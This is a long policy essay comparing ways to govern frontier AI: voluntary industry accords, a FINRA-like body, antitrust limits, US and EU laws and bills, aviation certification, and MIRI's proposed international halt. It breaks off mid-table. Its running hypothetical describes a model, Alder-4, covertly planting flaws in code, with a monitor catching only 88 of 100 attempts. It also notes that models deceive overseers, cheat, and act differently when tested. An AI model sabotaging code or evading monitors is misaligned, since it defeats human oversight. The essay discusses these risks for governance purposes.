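The closest thing to a joint commitment that the companies have signed is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreed with President Trump in September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* named Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, among those at the meeting.

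The companies promised controls, independent audits and board oversight, in four layers. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems, an obvious concern after the Hugging Face break-in. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed at the White House that the public needed to be confident the technology works as intended.

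The headline of Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* calls the accord "morally binding", and Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that it creates no legally binding rules. A public promise can still have some legal effect in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about what they do. That would help only if the promise were specific enough for someone to show that a company had broken it.

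Two later steps could give the accord more force. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering legal backing for it, and The Straits Times reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Altman has since used the accord as a basis for OpenAI's proposal. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, he said the laboratories had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and that a discussion of perplexity could further those goals. This is a reasonable use of the accord, but the proposal goes beyond what the companies promised. None of the commitments in these news reports sets a capability threshold or requires a company to stop at one. The accord corresponds to the loosest version of coordinated pausing, except that it adds audits and doesn't include a pause.

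### A standards body modelled on FINRA

An agreement among companies needs someone to write and apply its rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private non-profit, but it has far more legal power behind it than the common description "self-regulator" suggests.

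Congress authorized such bodies in 1938, and firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join one. FINRA drafts its rules, then files them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the markets. The SEC invites public comment, and most significant rules take effect only if it approves them. It can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

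FINRA also has something like a gate, since a new firm needs its approval before opening for business and an established firm needs approval again before a major change in what it does. Examiners inspect firms' records, and FINRA can demand documents and testimony. A hearing panel decides contested disciplinary cases. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar individuals from the industry. Firms and individuals can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

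An AI body built this way could answer most of the questions OpenAI left open. Its technical staff would set the threshold and examine the evidence, a panel would decide whether a developer could continue, and a public agency would review both the rules and the decisions. Changing a test might take months, which is slow for AI but faster than passing a new law each time.

The comparison fails first on membership. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal with the public, so firms accept its inspections and fines. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep training models. FINRA's power depends on a law that makes membership a condition of doing business, and a similar AI body without such a law would lack that power.

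The number of firms also matters. FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much effect on the rest or on its own budget. A frontier AI body might have six members, each providing so much of its money and expertise that little would remain if one or two left. The other members would also be direct competitors of any company under investigation.

FINRA also deals with misconduct understood for decades, such as stealing from clients or selling them unsuitable investments. Examiners know what records to ask for, and firms can often repay the customers they have harmed. Nobody has comparable experience of judging whether a very capable model is aligned, and the harm from a wrong judgement may be irreversible. Finally, a brokerage that wants American customers has to deal with American regulators, while a company can train a model in another country and publish its weights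 for anyone to download.

The companies discussed joint action again in September. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon. Later that month, according to Constantin, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The White House Accord followed, but eleven weeks after the interview OpenAI still did not have the agreement it wanted, and Altman and Brockman were still urging other developers to accept limits.

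### Whether the industry should police itself

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects that the industry should not police itself. His objection applies to joint rules as well as to a single company's own rules, and in some respects more strongly. A competitor can embarrass a developer that sets a weak standard by setting a better one, but once all the developers have agreed on the weak standard, nobody inside the industry has much reason to complain. The leading companies could also write requirements that they already meet and a new competitor could not afford.

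Altman wrote in April that key decisions about AI should be reached through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". An agreement in which a few companies decide how intelligent machines may become would fit badly with that principle, however cautious the limit they chose.

Supporters of joint rules can argue, as supporters of company rules do, that developers know the most and can act before a legislature does. They can also point out that FINRA does not leave brokers to judge themselves, since its board has more public members than industry members and the SEC can overrule it. Public supervision can also fail. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, and the SEC missed it too.

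Knowing the most doesn't entitle the industry to decide who has passed. FINRA is weak support for letting it decide, because a government agency oversees FINRA. Unlike a committee of the companies' own executives, a body with a majority of independent members and a public agency able to overturn its decisions would meet much of Karpf's objection.

### Whether competition law allows it

Even a well-designed agreement might be illegal. Alaga and Schuett singled out antitrust (competition) law as an obstacle to coordinated pausing. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they had good effects. For most others, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise by the leading AI companies not to build a better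 product until a condition is met could look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

A safety motive is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price for work. The engineers argued that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not let it consider whether competition was bad for the industry, and that such an argument should be made to Congress. The president's presence at the signing of an agreement would not be enough either. In 1940 the Court found that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme that officials had known about and tacitly approved.

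European law raises the same difficulty. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike a limit on AI, which would be meant to protect the public, the agreement deprived people of cleaner air. Still, the case shows that companies can break competition law by agreeing to hold back a technology, even if they never discuss prices.

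The antitrust risk depends on how the companies coordinate. OpenAI took little risk by publishing its own perplexity scores, because it made no agreement with anyone. Courts also allow competitors to develop safety standards together, particularly if the process is open and no company can manipulate it to exclude a competitor. Alaga and Schuett suggested that routing warnings through a third party, such as a shared auditor, could avoid some antitrust concerns, since the developers would not have to deal with each other directly. That would help less if each company signed its contract only on the understanding that its competitors would sign the same one, because a court could treat the contracts as one agreement.

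Companies can ask the US Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer would not stop a customer or a smaller competitor from suing. Congress can give firmer protection. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under an agreement that the government has approved and supervises. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

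In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. If Congress similarly placed an AI standards body under a public agency, developers would have a much stronger defence against antitrust claims, and the agency could overrule them if they set a limit too high.

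## The view that law should set the conditions and a public authority enforce them

The industry's own rules bind only the companies that accept them. Meta declined in 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for frontier models, SpaceX's AI company was missing from the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and a company that signed the White House Accord can drop its promises at little legal risk. A statute would bind every company that wants to do business where it applies. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a limit that a government imposes is not an agreement between competitors.

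Supporters of legislation also want someone accountable to the public to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that emerging technologies develop in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes what is profitable. He points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive proposes to slow the race, is currently winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere executive in that position could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on where a limit is set. Legislators have conflicts of interest too, but voters can remove them from office. OpenAI states support for the principle of public accountability in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for federal law.

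A government can also impose stronger penalties than expulsion from a voluntary body. It can fine a company for every day it disobeys, get a court order against it and prosecute the people responsible.

Anthropic used to think that binding rules were premature. In 2023 and 2024, nobody could say exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so the company backed laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that the risks had arrived. He now wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, with the power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

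### Three American designs

Three organisations published detailed plans for federal law in the summer of 2026. OpenAI released its blueprint first, and Anthropic (2026) issued its Advanced AI Framework eight days later, alongside Amodei's essay. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, followed in August with *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. All three plans would require developers to publish safety frameworks, admit outside assessors and report serious incidents, but they differ on who would have final authority.

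| Design | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can block a model | What the power reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Each developer, in its own safety framework | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | An agency, possibly only through a court | Deployment |
| OpenAI, June | Each developer, with a federal centre setting test methods | The federal centre before release, plus private auditors and assessors | Nobody but the developer | No blocking power, though assessors would look at internal use |
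| ARI, August | A federal regulator | Government examiners | The government, subject to quick review by a court | Development, internal use and release |

OpenAI's plan gives the main federal role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that already tests some models by agreement with their developers. The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop the release. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

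After a detailed review of the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the evaluation would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Opponents of the rule could therefore weaken it easily, because Congress could cut the centre's budget without changing the law. OpenAI argues in its defence that models improve through repeated release and correction, which a slow approval process would discourage, and that no single institution should be the gatekeeper.

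Anthropic's framework is more cautious than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. It offers legislators a range of possible powers and says they could begin with a lighter version. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of these powers. One would require the agency to seek its remedies in court. Another would bar it from acting on its own view of the risk and let it step in only if the required reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This second limit would protect developers from a politically motivated official, but it would also prevent the agency from acting when it had good reason to think a reassuring assessment was wrong.

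ARI would have the government make the judgement. A regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's framework and revise them periodically, without ever lowering the margin of safety. Government examiners would check both that a developer followed its framework and that the framework was good enough. The government could never delegate the second judgement to a private firm. Senior officials could also order an immediate halt to development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

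These differences would have mattered to Alder, the invented company whose monitoring software caught only 88 of 100 attempts by Alder-4 to plant flaws in its code. Alder wanted to use the model for research, not to sell it, so the pre-release evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint would not apply. A certified assessor might report the poor result to CAISI, but Alder could carry on. Under Anthropic's June framework, an evaluator could publish its disagreement with Alder's account of the risk. The agency might then be able to act, but the framework describes its remedies in terms of deployment, and it is unclear whether they would cover research use inside the company. ARI's plan would require Alder's framework to state in advance when Alder would stop. If Alder and the examiners disagreed about whether its monitoring was adequate, Alder would have to halt until they settled the dispute.

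ARI's plan is therefore the only one of the three with a real gate before release. But ARI leaves the content of the standards to a regulator that does not exist yet. ARI would require every framework to cover misalignment and loss of control, among other risks, but does not say what evidence about them would be good enough.

The plans also cover different companies. Anthropic's would apply to developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. ARI's thresholds are 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on training in the past year. Both organizations expect that a measure of capability may have to replace computing power, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

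The sharpest political dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. OpenAI wants a complete federal framework to replace state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could preempt state rules years before CAISI has working tests, leaving neither state nor federal rules in operation. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own framework. ARI would let compliance with federal rules count as compliance with equivalent or weaker state rules, while leaving states free to demand more. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that a weak federal law should not override any state laws.

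### What Amodei wanted by November

In his November essay, Amodei went well beyond the June framework. He outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

According to Parekh's summary, developers would have to assess a frontier model when they started training it or using it internally. Public agencies, or private testers they license, would then examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could stop a training run as well as a release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

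In September, Amodei suggested two ways to pace AI development. The government could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or block models that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards and security. He now prefers thresholds, run by a qualified agency, because they reward a company for making its model safer, whereas a cap would slow careful and careless developers equally.

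Parekh describes the combination as close to a licence to train, because the agency could refuse permission even when no disaster was imminent. The speed limit is a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day wait. It would end on schedule regardless of the test results, unless the agency used its other powers.

A training licence could also protect the companies that already have one from competition. Khan argued that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint would impose a cost on start-ups just as they tried to reach the frontier. The size of this effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests, which could be the government.

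### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they set risk thresholds, reduce risks, and weigh the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

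SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but no official decides whether a framework is good enough, and the law does not forbid a developer to proceed with a dangerous model. If Alder promised in its framework not to use a model for research until the monitoring software caught 95 attempts in 100, going ahead at 88 would break the law. But Alder could lower the threshold to 85 if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their firmest promises out of the legally required document, and OpenAI's separation of its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework may well have that effect.

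New York came closer to making safety a condition of deployment. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them, but like California's, it is essentially a disclosure law.

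In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from training a model until they were able to shut it down, and from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

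Illinois has since joined them with SB 315. OpenAI's blueprint treats the three state laws as a consensus that Congress can build on. But ARI concludes from them that a state can require a company to publish a framework without guaranteeing that the framework is adequate.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires providers to act as well as disclose. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over such models in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover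 or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Act does not require providers to wait for the Commission's approval. The closest requirement is in the safety chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice, which commits signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The Code is voluntary, though signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, but it largely exempts research before a model reaches the market and does not cover many purely internal uses. The Act might not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype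 in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The bills in Congress

No federal statute sets conditions for building or releasing a frontier model, but ARI reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on criteria it had not specified. If so, developers already need official permission to release their models, without the advantages of law, such as published standards and a right of appeal.

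The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts more duties on larger developers. The top tier is companies that over three years have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including for internal use, and to report at least every six months.

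The bill defines "adequate" as enough to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh "its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the likelihood and size of each. This is an unusual standard for a safety law. A model expected to bring enormous benefits could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one, and the developer will usually be the main source of claims about the benefits.

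After a bad report, the verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do about them. The verifier would then give an opinion on that response. The report would not stop the model, but if the verifier thought the danger amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a hearing could end it sooner. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, with each day counted separately, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison. An order would normally cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which matters if AI systems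 help to build their successors. Such an order would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act therefore reaches as far as ARI's design and further than both companies' June proposals. But it works as an emergency brake: the government has to show that a catastrophe is close, whereas at a gate the developer has to show that it is safe to continue. Alder's 88% would probably lead to a critical report and an improvement plan, and Alder-4 could go on doing research in the meantime.

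The FRONTIER Act's main political obstacle is preemption. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline under which more protective state laws would survive. A week later there was still no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

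The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, has a narrower aim. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, and in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and they would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

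The bill is an odd response to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. Broadband Breakfast noted that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A system would also have to cost over $100 million in computing to train and to have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so a brand-new model would seem not to be covered when people know least about it.

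Neither bill is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September and none had reached a full House vote. Lieu wants Congress to pass the kill switch measure before the session ends. Bills that have not passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. Lieu will then be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, and he is already drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. President Trump could still veto any bill that passed.

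### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Amodei's preferred comparison is with aviation, which has the kind of agency he wants for AI, one that can refuse permission. A company that designs a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate. The two sides agree on which safety rules apply, and the FAA adds special conditions for any feature the rules do not cover. They then settle how the company will show that it meets each rule, by calculation, ground test or flight test. FAA engineers review the evidence and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy the plane should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

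Before approval, the FAA also requires an experimental certificate for any prototype flight, even with only the manufacturer's own crew on board. The equivalent for AI would be a gate on internal use, which neither company's June plan had.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX through this process in March 2017. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing had added software, known as MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but key FAA staff kept working from the earlier description. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the checking, under a system of delegation that Congress had encouraged. Investigators for a House committee later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more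 than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off the software. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded them only after the second crash, when China and Europe had already done so.

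The Boeing 737 MAX case is usually, and rightly, taken to show that manufacturers should not check their own work. This counts against OpenAI's plan, which would leave the final decision to the developer. But the FAA had the power to refuse the certificate in 2017 and to ground the fleet in 2018. It failed because it knew too little about the software and acted too slowly on what it did know. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The power to block an AI model would likewise be of little use to an agency that learned about the model mainly from its developer.

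The change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees is the detail most relevant to AI, because it meant Boeing shipped a different version of the software from the one FAA staff had assessed. AI developers constantly change their models and the tools around them, so a regulator has to decide which changes require a new test. OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act both recognise this problem but leave those changes to be defined later.

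AI regulators would have a harder job than the FAA. Engineers can estimate a rate such as one failure in a billion flight hours because they understand how metal and wiring fail, and because airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year. Nobody can estimate a comparable rate for a model deceiving the people who oversee it. Unlike an aeroplane, a model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Boeing's approval took about five years from application to certificate, while AI developers replace their best models within months.

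### Slow legislatures and inexpert regulators

Amodei accepts that law is slow. He wrote in June that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years that Congress might take to act. Putting a law into effect takes more time. Khan notes that four years after a 2022 act on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and developers would not need an assessment until a year after the first licence. If officials used all their time, the first required assessment could not come until at least 18 months after the bill became law.

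The standard reply is to put duties and powers in the statute and leave the technical details to a regulator who can revise them. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of the rules for safety frameworks, and ARI would update its standards on a regular cycle. This helps, though binding rules still need public notice and comment. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its threshold for computing power but not lower it, which is strange because better training methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

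Emergency powers are the other answer, because they need no detailed rules and the Secretary of Commerce could use them as soon as the law took effect. But they are a poor substitute for a working standard, because a model can be too worrying to put into wider use without posing an imminent catastrophe, much as the Boeing 737 MAX was between its two crashes. Slow rules and a fast emergency power would leave that case uncovered. State law is a partial remedy. California has had a statute in force for almost a year, while Congress has passed none, but the California statute requires only disclosure.

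Amodei traces the objection about expertise to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central authorities lack the scattered knowledge that good decisions require. He pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The knowledge gap between regulators and industry is unusually wide in AI, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them and earn far more than civil servants.

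Most of the plans try to bring in people who have the missing knowledge. OpenAI's plan would let CAISI hire quickly, pay competitively and take on researchers for temporary tours of duty. ARI suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory and having a permanent team watch each developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. The small number of developers makes this more practical. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and thinks government assessors could be quicker and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Officials also know things that companies don't, particularly about weapons and foreign intelligence, though Khan warns they would need new clearances and data-sharing arrangements before they could use that knowledge to test models.

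Hiring well would narrow the knowledge gap between the regulator and the companies, but some of the knowledge the regulator needs does not exist yet. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks CAISI to evaluate loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure either. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies it would be evaluating.

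## The view that development should stop until safety is shown

Licences, audits and emergency orders all let developers keep building more capable models under supervision. Some researchers and lawmakers think this is too permissive. They want frontier development to stop now and resume only when people know how to make a far more capable system safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for stopping development until safety is shown. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it, and MIRI published it in November 2025. The researchers start from the fact that developers do not write a model's goals into it, and that nobody can read its goals from the numbers that training produces or set them by hand. Developers have also failed at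 easier problems. Users can still talk models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect the harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

Supporters of a halt think humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including wars and engineered pandemics, but that nobody could correct the mistake if a system permanently took power from people. Engineers normally learn from accidents, as Boeing and its regulators did after the 737 MAX crashes, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave no chance to do so.

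The argument is meant to hold even if disaster is unlikely. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of human extinction enough to justify a halt, and note that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions and could be much too high or too low. Even if they are right, supporters of a halt still have to show that it would lower the risk.

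### Who has to prove what

Supporters of a halt would ask developers to prove more than a gate would require. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a call, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would be "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

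One company's evidence could not meet that standard. Suppose the monitoring software at Alder, the invented developer, caught all 100 attempts by Alder-4 to plant flaws in its code. Alder still could not build a superintelligence, because researchers in general would have to agree that the methods work on systems far more capable than Alder-4. Nobody has specified how many researchers must agree for a consensus to count as "broad", so a stubborn minority might hold up development for years.

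The reason for placing the burden of proof on developers is that going ahead too soon may leave no chance to correct the mistake. If Alder waits unnecessarily, people lose the benefits in the meantime, but Alder can still build the system later. This difference is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be, and it becomes a weaker reason the more harm waiting does.

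### The proposed international agreement

The MIRI plan would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need no permission.

These limits are low. The upper one is a tenth of the threshold at which European law presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Some models released in 2025 had already passed it, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods would get more ability out of the same computing power by the time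 an agreement took effect.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one, so anyone using a small hidden cluster could make little progress.

If research continued, developers could do more with the same computing power each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power required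 by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years' progress at once.

The agreement would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call banning research controversial and normally a bad idea. They want the prohibition to be narrow, with explicit exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Developers could use only approved methods in the training runs that remained legal, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

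The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Each could check the other's compliance independently, because neither would trust the other. Members would restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out, impose sanctions if necessary, and, as a last resort, disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

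The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting them:

- Alignment researchers have a record, going back years, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
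- A single, globally monitored project does the development, and does it cautiously.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The plan gives an exact figure for when a developer must stop training, but no comparable test for when it may start again.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would have serious drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers to centralise computing and track researchers. On this last point, they argue that racing ahead is worse, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. The plan also leaves existing chips intact, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. Destroying the chips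 and the factories that make them might delay such a country by a decade or more, but would make the agreement harder to accept.

Developments since 2025 have made the plan harder to carry out as written. It restricts training but leaves existing models mostly unrestricted, which is safe only if those models can't do much AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would also need to control how people use it, and that this would be more invasive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code. Coding is only part of research, but a halt agreed now would probably need some of those controls from the start.

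### Slowing down without a complete halt

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its *AI 2040*, released in July, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan would make all AI research public, so that violations are easier to spot and a company gains less from a discovery. Chips that companies could not use for frontier training would pile up during a long slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, the race could resume very fast. The plan addresses this risk with "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on the nuclear one.

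Soon after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four measures, which it called tentative, that the United States could take alone.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

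Another measure would ration computing power. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish. If Alder had 100,000 chips, it could use up to 5,000 to make its models more capable. The rule relies on publication because officials would struggle to tell safety research from other AI research. If Alder used its 25,000 safety chips to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its rival Birch.

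The government could restrict which models companies use for AI research instead of rationing computing power. The group's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If Alder finishes a new model every six months, the dates would be as follows.

| Model | Finishes training | May do AI research from |
|---|---|---|
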